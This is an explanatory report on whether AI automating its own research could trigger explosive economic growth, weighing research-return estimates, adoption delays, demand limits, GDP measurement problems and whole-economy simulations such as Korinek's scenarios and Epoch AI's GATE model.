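Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff, which has increased about 2.4-fold a year at leading AI developers. The estimate of efficiency growth combines four sources, which differ widely. Dividing each by staff growth separately shows how much depends on the choice:

| Evidence | Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency return |
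|---|---|---|
| Running cost of open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Compute needed to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Compute needed for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Improvements to language models that work at any scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |

The combined estimate is a 2.5-fold gain a year and a return of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The lowest figure in the table is so much lower than the others because most of the measured gains in training came from changes that help larger models more. If compute stopped growing, developers might find far fewer such gains.

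To estimate the capability return, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. The lengths of METR's tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work still left to people. The resulting return is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. METR didn't choose its tasks to represent the work of an AI laboratory, so the 60% could be well off. But if the other inputs stay the same, the return is still about 1.4 even at the lowest value Tadepalli considers for the distribution of task lengths.

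Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the published evidence. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of them. In 37%, only efficiency improved too slowly, in 7% only capability did, and in the remaining 7% both did. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the data are too weak to support one.

The finding that efficiency is the likelier limit is more robust. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of simulations, and its growth rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress keeps accelerating. Progress accelerated in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Whether AI research can speed itself up therefore depends mainly on how quickly AI gets cheaper to run at a given level of performance.

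Even if progress accelerates, it may do so slowly. With a return of 1.07, doubling all the research done so far raises the rate of progress by only 5%. With a return of 2.21, the top of the interval for whichever return is lower, the same doubling of research more than doubles the rate.

The central estimate also counts only staff as research effort, although compute for experiments has grown quickly too. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of spending. If experimental compute grew 3.3-fold a year and took half the research budget, the efficiency return would drop to about 0.9, while the capability return would stay well above 1. This makes the 49% look somewhat high. Two other simplifications could make it too low. The model assumes that people always keep some research tasks, and it would count AI that chose research directions better than any person only as more efficient.

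In practice, developers keep adding chips. If compute for AI research and efficiency each grow 2.5-fold a year, the supply of AI research labour grows about sixfold a year. Progress can then be very fast even if it would slow down on a fixed number of chips.

### Can better thinking replace experiments?

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. Suppose a laboratory gets 100 times as much thinking but no more experimental compute, and the two have equal weight in research. Research output then rises about 35-fold if the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, but only by 8% if it is 0.1.

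Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Their basic model gives an elasticity of 2.58, so thinking and compute can easily replace each other. Laboratories could, for example, choose experiments more carefully or run smaller ones.

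Their other model counts experiments close to the size of the best current AI models. Although computation got cheaper, these AI models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The estimated elasticity here is −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments. In that case, AI research could not keep accelerating on fixed compute unless ideas got easier to find as technology advanced. If they did, human researchers could have produced the same acceleration without AI.

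The data aren't good enough to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experimental compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not matter much, but if the ratio changed over time, either model's estimate could be badly wrong.

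Newer tests suggest an answer between these extremes. In *TasteVal*, an AI matched the best experts' results with less than half the chip time, so better choices replaced some experiments. In *Athanor*, chip time made up 91% of the cost of an AI-run research campaign. When thinking is such a small share of the cost, better judgement matters more than cheaper agents. Halving the number of experiments would have saved about 45%, while making the agents free would have saved only 9%.

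### How much AI sped up research in 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. They measured AI's abilities with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual gain had been about 9% per point since the first coding agents appeared, though it was rising.

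A loop of this strength eventually makes progress two and a half times as fast as it would be without the loop. Each round of progress causes 9/15, or 60%, as much progress in the next, and all the rounds together add up to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the first. Progress stays that fast only while staff and compute keep growing.

After seeing internal data, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic had METR withhold most of the evidence it found most informative. The result is also weaker evidence about messy tasks, where progress is harder to measure.

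This is better evidence than developers had offered before. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because the sample was small and people judge such questions poorly. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research.

OpenAI estimated in November that, without help, its agents had completed 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks given to them in October, up from 23% in March. If those tasks were typical of all research and checking the results took no time, the same staff could get through almost twice as much work. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and presumably pick ones that suit the agents. The agents also fail far more often on complex code than on routine monitoring, so the harder work could still delay the rest.

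### From AI research to world output

Faster AI research raises world output only if the resulting AI is useful outside AI laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to most firms. Narrow abilities could improve very quickly while broad ones lag, perhaps because developers lack the data to teach them.

Suppose AI does 30% of the economy's tasks at a tenth of the human cost, and the elasticity between tasks is 0.5. If research cuts the cost by another factor of ten but AI learns no new tasks, output rises by 19%. If research also lets AI do half of all tasks, output doubles. Tadepalli finds that running cost is more likely to be the limit within AI research, but in the rest of the economy the range of tasks AI can do may matter more once AI is cheap.

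*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several parts of the economy at once. Better software helps people design chips, for example, and better chips help them improve software. Higher output also pays for more research and more compute. Growth accelerates without limit if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

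*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the threshold for this at only 13% of tasks, if AI does the same share in every sector. In the earlier economy with a single kind of technology, where r is 0.32, AI would have to do about 69% of tasks in both production and research. A likely reason for the difference is that the paper treats chips and AI software as separate sectors, and research on chips has historically run into diminishing returns much more slowly than other research. In the paper's model, automating 8% of tasks is enough to double long-run growth. If growth started at 2% a year, it would rise to 4%, and the doubling time would fall from 35 years to under 18.

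In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. This version of the model uses the Cobb–Douglas form, so scarce human work never becomes a severe bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that such bottlenecks matter, but find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They also note that an economy just past the threshold for an explosion might take many decades to reach one. In Anthropic's model of the whole economy, by contrast, AI has a small effect on innovation.

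The 13% and six-year figures illustrate how strongly the loops could reinforce one another, but they are poor forecasts. By Jones and Tonetti's estimates, machines, including computers, have already taken over far more than 13% of the tasks people did in 1950, and growth has not accelerated. The model covers only future automation by AI, but this history is a good reason to doubt that it can leave out bottlenecks.

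The loops also run at different speeds. New software can spread to data centres within days, but a better chip needs a new design and production run, and a larger supply of chips needs new factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software research could sustain an acceleration by itself at about 50%. It gives 65% for research on chip technology and 80% for building more chips. Building more chips is therefore the loop most likely to keep going, but also the slowest to start.

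## Why adoption, demand and measurement delay growth

Developers can send a better AI model to every data centre within days, but the firms that could profit from it may take years to change how they work. Until they do, even cheap AI adds little to output.

### From affordable AI to higher output

Electric motors are the standard example of a technology that was slow to raise productivity. American factories began buying them in the 1880s, but most of the gain came in the 1920s. Early buyers replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. Owners saved much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work.

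A firm may delay reorganising if it expects the cost to fall. Suppose an insurer could save $500,000 a year by using AI to process its claims. Rebuilding the department would cost $2 million now, or $1.4 million next year with better tools. At an interest rate of 8%, waiting a year cuts the rebuilding cost by about $700,000 but gives up $500,000 of savings, so the insurer waits. If the cost keeps falling by 30% a year, it goes ahead the year after.

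AI can only run compatible machinery, so adoption may have to wait until old equipment wears out. If warehouse conveyors last 20 years and owners won't scrap working ones, only about 5% of warehouses can switch to AI each year.

Uncertainty about the law can block the use of AI that is already much cheaper than a person. Suppose an AI reads a medical scan for $1, a radiologist charges $50, and one AI reading in 100,000 leads to a claim for $1 million. Insurance should then cost about $10 a scan. But if nobody knows how courts will treat such claims, an insurer might charge $100, and the hospital would keep the radiologist.

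Checking AI work takes time as well as money. A firm that wants ten times as much AI work may need many more experienced reviewers, who take years to train. The firm also needs buyers for the extra work. A law firm that drafts contracts in half the time produces no more of them unless its clients want more. It may employ fewer lawyers instead, and total output then rises only when the lawyers it no longer employs find new work. Rinehart (2026) told a United States Senate committee in June that gains on single tasks do not automatically become measurable gains in productivity, partly because so much depends on complementary investment.

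### How the speed of adoption changes peak growth

Use of a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again at the end. A simple version is

A(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−kt))

where A is use as a share of its eventual level, t is the number of years from the midpoint, and k sets the speed. Use takes D = 4.4/k years to rise from 10% to 90%. Suppose AI eventually multiplies output by M, and each further point of use raises output by the same percentage. At the midpoint, adoption then adds about

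1.1 × ln M / D

to the yearly growth rate. The table shows growth in the fastest year, including 3% from other sources, with doubling times in brackets.

| Years from 10% to 90% of eventual use | AI eventually doubles output | AI eventually raises output tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% (3.9 years) | 69% (1.3 years) |
| 15 | 8.4% (8.6 years) | 22% (3.5 years) |
| 30 | 5.6% (13 years) | 12% (6.1 years) |

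For growth to pass 30% in even one year, AI would have to raise output about threefold if adoption took five years, 24-fold if it took fifteen, and nearly 600-fold if it took thirty.

It is hard to predict the rest of the adoption curve from its early part. When use is at 1% of its eventual level, adoption adds only 4% as much to growth as it will at the midpoint. If AI eventually doubles output, adoption at this early stage adds 0.6 percentage points a year to growth with five-year adoption and 0.2 points with fifteen-year adoption. Economists would struggle to find either effect in national statistics.

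Running costs can spread AI adoption over many years, even if firms adopt it as soon as it pays. If the ratio of AI's cost to the cost of human labor differed a thousandfold between tasks and fell only as fast as chips improve, the last task would become affordable to automate about 23 years after the first.

Growth returns to its old rate once adoption is complete, unless the technology also leads to further advances. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of an invention that raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it. The paper contrasts the light bulb with the dynamo, which led to many further innovations, and the microscope, which helped people make discoveries.

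### Wide but shallow use in 2026

Estimates of how many firms use AI differ widely. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey that asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. In this survey, 69% of businesses reported using AI, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. But *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) found from Census Bureau data that only about 18% of American firms had adopted it by the end of 2025. The Census Bureau surveys many very small firms, and the two surveys probably also differ in what they count as use.

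Firms that have adopted AI mostly use it lightly. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at typical American firms, who reported higher productivity and expected further gains, especially in finance and high-skill services. The measured gains were smaller than the executives believed. They came mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. In November, economists told Kevin Warsh of the US Federal Reserve that firms, not the technology, set the pace of adoption, according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

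Light use of AI raises output per hour very little. Suppose 69% of firms use AI for a tenth of their work, AI cuts the time for that work by 30%, and staff use half of the saved time productively. Output per hour rises by about 1%, or a third of a point a year if this takes three years. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some estimates count all the saved time as productive. If the same firms used AI for half of their work, cut the time for that work by 60% and used all of the saved time productively, output per hour would rise by 26%. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from heavier use by firms that already have AI.

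Staff economists at the Federal Reserve reached a similar view of the national figures. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on investment, adoption, prices, jobs and productivity. It was published in November, but most of the analysis was completed in June. The economists found that AI use was growing rapidly but that most firms used it lightly or not at all. They attribute the pickup in American productivity growth in recent years mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI, though they still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity.

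The economist Alex Imas is more inclined to see an effect of AI in the data. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he first found no sign of one in national statistics, but changed his mind in March after a large upward revision. The two readings are compatible if AI has added a few tenths of a percentage point to a recovery that had other causes. The timing is evidence against a much larger contribution, since the increase began before firms had the tools and so can't be mainly due to them.

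### Spending on AI is not the same as gains from AI

Building data centres raises output before anyone uses them productively. To isolate this effect, Furman ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the investment boom. In his simulation, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeds its earlier trend from mid-2024, and the excess reaches 1.3% of American GDP in the third quarter of 2026. Because imports supply three quarters of the extra investment, GDP rises by only 0.3%.

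Adding the boom in share prices, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, doubles the gain to about 0.6%. If the building boom and the stock gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. Furman leaves out all productivity gains from AI. He thinks small ones have begun, but that the signs are debatable.

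This result comes from one model and depends on how strongly the central bank responds to higher demand. Even so, it is a reason not to treat a year of strong American GDP growth as evidence that AI is making workers more productive. Carollo and colleagues also found that AI-related demand had raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to increase overall inflation.

### When only one step gets faster

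AI may speed up one step of a job and leave the others as slow as before. A firm can then use AI heavily and still finish only a little more work.

Suppose coding is 40% of the work behind each release of a program, and design, review, testing and approval are the rest. If AI makes coding three times as fast and nothing else changes, each release takes 73% as much work as before, so the same team can make 36% more releases. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 67%. The team might also use the extra code to make each release larger or better, which would not show up in a count of releases.

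More releases don't necessarily lead to more use, either. Users have limited time to try new programs, and many already have one that works. Some of the extra releases may also be programs that nobody bothered to write before because few people wanted them.

### Moll and Imas's case against double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively. But they think growth above 10% a year, which would double output in less than 7.3 years, is extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5%, which would double output in 14 to 18 years, a much more reasonable baseline, though not a forecast. Moll has also bet against American output per person growing 15% in a year by the end of 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026).

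Moll and Imas recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before guessing a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as today. If growth starts slowly, it has to be faster later to reach the same level. For example, if growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1% over the next ten for output to double within the 15 years. At 6.1%, output doubles about every 12 years.

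They accept that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. But they argue that such models rely on five assumptions, all of which must hold:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
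- AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.

Fast automation across the economy would require firms to adopt AI much faster than they did in 2026. An AI company can give a new model to its programmers the day it is ready, but a hospital or a builder has to deal with licences, old equipment and staff who have little spare time. Moll and Imas suspect that people in the AI industry extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy.

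Spending may move away from whatever AI makes cheap. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational" goods, which Imas defined on the Dwarkesh Podcast as those whose value depends partly on a human being involved. The economist Diane Coyle gives artificial light as an example of such a shift in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). Buying an hour of good reading light took three hours of labour in the mid-19th century and less than half a second by the late 20th. Despite this more than 20,000-fold fall, electricity generation now makes up only about 2% of British GDP.

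Demand can delay growth because people can have enough of a particular good. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* gives the example of clothing. A 19th-century family with one or two changes of clothes per person bought more as prices fell, but once the closets were full, further price cuts mostly freed money for health care, education and recreation. This slows growth only if people spend the savings on things that AI can't supply cheaply, rather than on other automated goods.

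Companies could find it harder to sell their output if automation moves income from workers to owners. If $100 billion a year moved from people who spend 95% of their income to people who spend 50%, consumption would fall by $45 billion a year. Total spending would hold up if the owners invested the difference, but they may hesitate to build factories while customers are buying less. According to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026), a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde gives either growth rate depending on how saving responds. Output doubles in about 6 years at the higher rate and 32 at the lower.

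Firms also need to earn back what they invest. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast Epoch After Hours describes the view that innovators need a patent or trade secret to cover their costs. On that view, the rapid turnover that already threatens AI developers' returns could also discourage invention in other industries.

Cyber incidents are probably a smaller obstacle unless they are catastrophic. The damage lowers output, but it slows growth only while losses are rising as a share of output. If yearly losses rose from nothing to 10% of output over five years, growth would be about two percentage points lower during those years and would then recover. Fear of attacks could do more harm by keeping AI out of banks, hospitals and power grids.

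Research can speed up inside AI companies without speeding up everywhere. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is evidence of a speedup inside AI companies. But a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, and a new material needs a factory. Adopting each discovery then takes more time.

Moll and Imas are persuasive about the next few years, but double-digit growth may not need all five assumptions. In the ceiling model, with an elasticity of 0.5, automating half of all tasks over ten years gives growth of 15% a year even if research doesn't speed up. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, AI workers can produce explosive growth without any improvement in technology. Both results still require fast automation, heavy investment and buyers for the output.

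The five conditions are also related, because AI good enough to automate the whole economy quickly could probably automate research too. The chance that all five hold is therefore higher than the product of their separate chances. If each had a 70% chance of holding, for example, that product would be only 17%.

### Ways adoption could speed up

AI can do some of the work of its own adoption, such as rewriting old software, documenting how an office works, training staff and preparing applications to regulators. If it cut the insurer's rebuilding cost from $2 million to $200,000, the change would pay for itself in about five months. Firms might wait for the cheaper tools if they were announced a year early, but the delay would be short.

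Firms might need little reorganisation to use human-level AI. A firm could give it an account, a manager and the same instructions as a new remote employee. Moll and Imas argue that adding AI to the economy is different from adding a million workers. This is true of present systems, which do some parts of a job very well and fail at others. It would be less true of AI that could do every part of the job, and the manager's job too. Evidence from 2026 is therefore a better guide to the adoption of current AI than to that of human-level AI.

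New firms can also design their work around AI while older ones hesitate to adopt it. Suppose such firms produce 1% of an industry's output, and their sales double every year relative to those of older firms. They would produce half the industry's output in under seven years. This could happen in software or advertising, where a start-up needs little equipment. In electricity or hospital care, new firms still need sites, licences and years of construction.

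Competition between countries pushes governments to relax restrictive rules. If one country grows at 10% a year (doubling every 7.3 years) and an equally rich neighbour grows at 2% (doubling every 35 years), the first is more than twice as rich as the second after ten years. The neighbour's government would then have a strong reason to copy the faster-growing country's rules. Erdil and Besiroglu consider regulation and slow automation among nine objections to explosive growth and conclude that none decisively rules it out.

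However, one country's boom would take a while to show in world output. Suppose a country with 1% of world output grows by 30% a year, doubling in 2.6 years, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. World output grows by only 3.3% a year at first, a rate that would double it in 21 years. World growth takes about 15 years to reach 10%.

In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu points out that countries catching up with richer ones have grown at double-digit rates many times. Those countries could copy methods that already worked and sell to customers abroad, neither of which the whole world can do. But their growth shows that firms, workers and governments can reorganise at that pace when the gains are large.

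### What output statistics miss

GDP counts most services at the price people pay. If somebody gets advice from a free chatbot instead of paying an adviser $300, measured output falls until they spend the $300 on something else, even though they are no worse off.

Improvements in quality are also hard to measure. Suppose an accountant charges the same fee but uses AI to find twice as many tax savings. Measured output stays the same unless statisticians treat the better service as a price cut. This problem could matter more as AI improves. The economist Anton Korinek told Understanding AI that much of the growth from very advanced AI would come from better quality and new goods, not larger quantities.

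Statisticians count a new data centre as investment, but firms often record the costs of training models, refining data and creating applications as operating expenses. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) concludes that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution while understating its wider effects on productivity.

Even perfect data would give AI a small weight once it became cheap. Growth in total output is roughly

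growth = sum of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

over all goods. If AI services make up 4% of spending and their quantity doubles in a year, they add about 4 points to growth. If prices then fall so far that AI's share shrinks to 1%, another doubling adds only 1 point, although the additional amount of AI work is larger than before.

The choice of prices can change measured growth enormously. Suppose people spend half their money on AI services and half on care, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two. Suppose also that the quantity of AI services then rises 100-fold while the quantity of care stays the same.

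| Prices used to add up the two goods | Measured rise in output |
|---|---|
| Prices before the change | 50-fold |
| Prices updated continuously | almost 2-fold |
| Prices after the change | 1% |

Valuing output at the old prices counts every extra unit of AI work as much as the scarce early ones, while valuing it at the new prices counts even the early ones as almost nothing, because AI work has become so cheap. Countries such as the United States update their price weights regularly, so their figures would be close to the middle row. The weight on AI work correctly shrinks as it becomes abundant, because people then place little value on one more unit.

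GDP statistics miss the value of free services and some quality improvements, but these omissions are probably modest so far. If free AI were worth $1,000 a year to each of 200 million Americans, the total would be $200 billion, or about 0.6% of American GDP. Counting it would add 0.2 points a year to growth if the benefit had built up over three years. Much faster growth could not go unnoticed for long. If true growth were 10% a year and measured growth were 2%, uncounted annual output would exceed measured annual output after ten years.

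## What whole-economy simulations predict

The forces that speed up or slow down growth affect one another. For example, firms that adopt AI need chips and buildings, and a shortage of either raises prices and slows further adoption. Economists simulate whole economies to see what happens when several of these forces act at once.

### The United States up to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy for the Anthropic Institute, a research body of the AI developer Anthropic. It has separate inputs for capability, the share of all paid work that AI can affect, and deployment, the share of that work that people actually do with AI. The paper puts these at 14% and 10% in mid-2026, so AI was involved in 1.4% of work. Three scenarios raise both figures to different levels by 2030. The paper assigns no probabilities to the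 scenarios.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost of a task with AI, relative to the cost without it | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Output compared with a path without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Doubling time | 29 years | 13 years | 4.5 years |

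The growth rates compound continuously, so a rate of 15.4% raises output by 16.6% over a year. Without AI, the model economy grows by 2% a year and doubles every 35 years. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults and used their expectations about AI as inputs to the model. The median result was growth of 5.3% a year and a doubling time of 13 years, close to the substantial scenario.

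Running cost enters the model only through the third row, as a cut in the cost of each task. Even in the extreme scenario, a task done with AI still costs nearly half as much as before, about the same ratio as in the earlier two-hour software example once checking and repairs were included. But the scenario assumes that AI saves money wherever people use it, so the model is of little use for studying work that AI can do only at a loss. Firms would give tasks back to people only if demand for AI raised the price of capital, relative to wages, by more than AI's cost advantage.

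The extreme scenario also requires very fast adoption. If deployment follows the model's S-shaped curve, it takes about 6 years to go from 10% to 90%, compared with 9 years in the substantial scenario and 19 in the modest one. Much of the resulting growth is a level effect, meaning a one-time rise in output. The model lets AI affect only cognitive work, which is 62% of all work. In the extreme scenario, AI already does 30% of all work by 2030 and adds about 13 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would take over the remaining cognitive work in under three years.

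### How much capital the extreme scenario needs

When AI takes over a task, it needs chips, buildings and other capital, and the person who used to do the task can do something else. Output therefore rises partly because the economy has more capital. In the extreme scenario, higher productivity adds roughly 13% to output, extra capital adds about 23%, and unemployment subtracts about 5%.

The size of this gain depends on how readily people supply more capital when it earns more. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by 3% for each 1% rise in the rent that capital earns. They also ran the model with other values:

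| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rent | Output gain, substantial | Output gain, extreme | Change in average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.4% | 21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% (main case) | 8.3% | 32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6% | 9.1% | 37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited, at an unchanged rent | 10.0% | 43.3% | +30.1% |

The main case looks optimistic because it requires so much investment in less than four years. By 2030 the economy would need 56% more capital than it would otherwise have. In the model, capital is worth about 3.5 years of output, so the extra capital would cost around $66 trillion, or $19 trillion a year from mid-2026. That annual figure is about 60% of current American GDP and more than twenty times what Furman estimates the country now spends on data centres and their equipment.

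Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They argue that AI work relies heavily on compute, which investors worldwide can finance and builders can install in a year or two. This is a good argument that the supply of compute could respond quickly, but the model has only one kind of capital, so it cannot show whether chips and power plants would arrive in time. Even the run with the least elastic supply needs about $39 trillion of extra capital, so its 21% gain may also be too high for 2030.

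### Robots and research in the American model

The model leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. Physical work therefore remains available to displaced office workers, but many take a long time to find a job. In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9% and output is 32.4% above the path without AI. Output would be 36.6% above that path if wages adjusted fully and immediately.

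In the model, AI-driven research adds little. Research receives a set share of GDP, so when output is a third higher, so is the research budget. This would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but the gain takes decades to build up and reaches only 0.6% by 2030. New ideas don't make AI better in the model, so any gains from AI improving itself have to come from the scenario's assumptions about capability and cost.

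Korinek and colleagues call the Anthropic Institute model's estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound. Korinek also co-wrote the paper with Davidson, Halperin and others in which automating 13% of tasks is enough for growth to accelerate without limit. The results differ because the Anthropic Institute model omits the feedback from research to better chips and software that the other paper includes.

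Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a companion to the paper, describes objections from economists who read a draft. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible.

### Growth after full automation

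In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) let automation continue until there are no tasks left that only people can do. Tasks in their model differ in how much compute a machine needs to do them, and machines can do those below a threshold that rises exponentially. They simulate a stylised economy, not the United States or the world.

In the business-as-usual scenario, some tasks are always too complex for machines, and the share left to people shrinks by 1% a year. Output grows by about 2% a year and doubles every 35 years, as the ceiling rule implies for an elasticity of 0.5. In two other scenarios, machines can do every task after 20 years or after 5, the two ends of the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) identifies the assumed spread of task complexity as the key difference between the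 scenarios.

Once machines can do everything, people and machines simply add up, as in Restrepo's model, and growth settles at a continuous rate of 18%. Output then rises by 20% over a full year and doubles every 3.9 years. Faster automation brings this growth forward but doesn't change the final rate, which follows from the reinvestment formula:

g = s × A − δ = 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 18%

Here A is the yearly output from a dollar of capital. People save 56% of output because capital earns 40% a year after depreciation. If they saved 40%, growth would be 10% a year and output would double in about 7 years. If they saved 25%, growth would be 2.5% a year and doubling would take 28 years, even though machines could do all the work.

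The value of A matters as much. Today's world economy produces only about 25 to 30 cents of output a year per dollar of capital. If A were 0.3 and people were as patient as Korinek and Suh assume, output would grow 8% a year and double in nearly 9 years. Their 18% growth rate is therefore best read as an illustration of growth when capital is very productive and people save most of their income.

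Running cost hardly matters in the main version of Korinek and Suh's model. A task that needs a lot of compute is automated later, but once it is, one unit of capital replaces one unit of labour, just as for a task that needs little. They deal with expensive compute in an extension, where AI suddenly becomes able to do many more tasks but nobody has yet built the computers to run it. People keep doing the work, and each computer earns as much as the worker it could replace. Investors then put all their money into computers. Wages fall until machines have replaced everyone in those tasks, then recover as the remaining workers get more computers to work with. The return on computers drops to that on other capital. Korinek and Suh note that this adjustment could take a long time, but don't estimate how long.

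Other extensions change long-run growth. If production also needs an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, growth eventually stops, even if that input has a weight of only 10%. This doesn't happen in Hanson's economy, where technology keeps improving. If machines also automate research in Korinek and Suh's model, output becomes infinite shortly after year ten in their illustration. They consider both effects plausible but don't model them together.

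### Davidson's compute-centric model

Korinek and Suh choose the date of full automation, whereas Tom Davidson tried in 2023 to derive the speed of automation from the growth of compute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes his model as including feedback between what AI can do and how productive AI research is.

Each task in the model becomes automatable when developers have trained an AI with enough compute, adjusted for better algorithms. The AI also needs compute to do the task after training. The speed of the transition depends on the FLOP gap, Davidson's term for how much more training compute AI needs to do every task than to have its first large effect on the economy. If adjusted compute grows tenfold a year, the transition takes four years when the gap is a factor of 10,000 and two years when it is a factor of 100.

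Davidson's median estimate was that training an AI to do every task would take 10^36 operations. That is 20 billion times the largest training run as of early 2025 and, by an estimate that Epoch AI cites, about a trillion times what a person's brain performs in 30 years. The figure was very uncertain. A hundredfold error would shift the date of full automation by two years if adjusted compute grew tenfold a year.

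The size of a training run has since become a poorer guide to what AI can do, because models now get much of their best performance from computing for longer on each task. AI can therefore do a task before training runs reach the size matched to it, but at a high running cost.

### GATE: letting investment drive automation

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, uses Davidson's FLOP gap and adds a decision about how much to invest. An imaginary planner for the world economy divides each year's output between consumption, chips, hardware and software research, and ordinary capital. The planner also divides compute between training, which lets AI do more tasks, and running AI workers. Higher output then pays for more of all of these. Expanding the stock of chips gets steeply more expensive if the planner does it in less than about two years.

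An AI worker needs more compute to do harder tasks. The table shows the model's default figures and what the chips would cost at 2025 prices, when a dollar's worth of chips could perform about 10^18 operations a year.

| Task | Operations per worker per year | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 10^15 | a tenth of a cent |
| Halfway up the scale | 3 × 10^19 | $32 |
| Four fifths of the way up | 1.6 × 10^22 | $16,000 |
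| Hardest | 10^24 | $1 million |

Most work is therefore very cheap to automate once an AI has had enough training. The hardest tasks would cost around $350,000 a year for each worker replaced, including wear and interest, or about 25 times the world's average pay. At the model's starting rates of progress in chips and software, the cost would match average pay in a little over three years. These figures are guesses based partly on the human brain. Under Epoch AI's range for how steeply the computing requirement rises, the chips for the hardest tasks could cost between $10,000 and $100 million.

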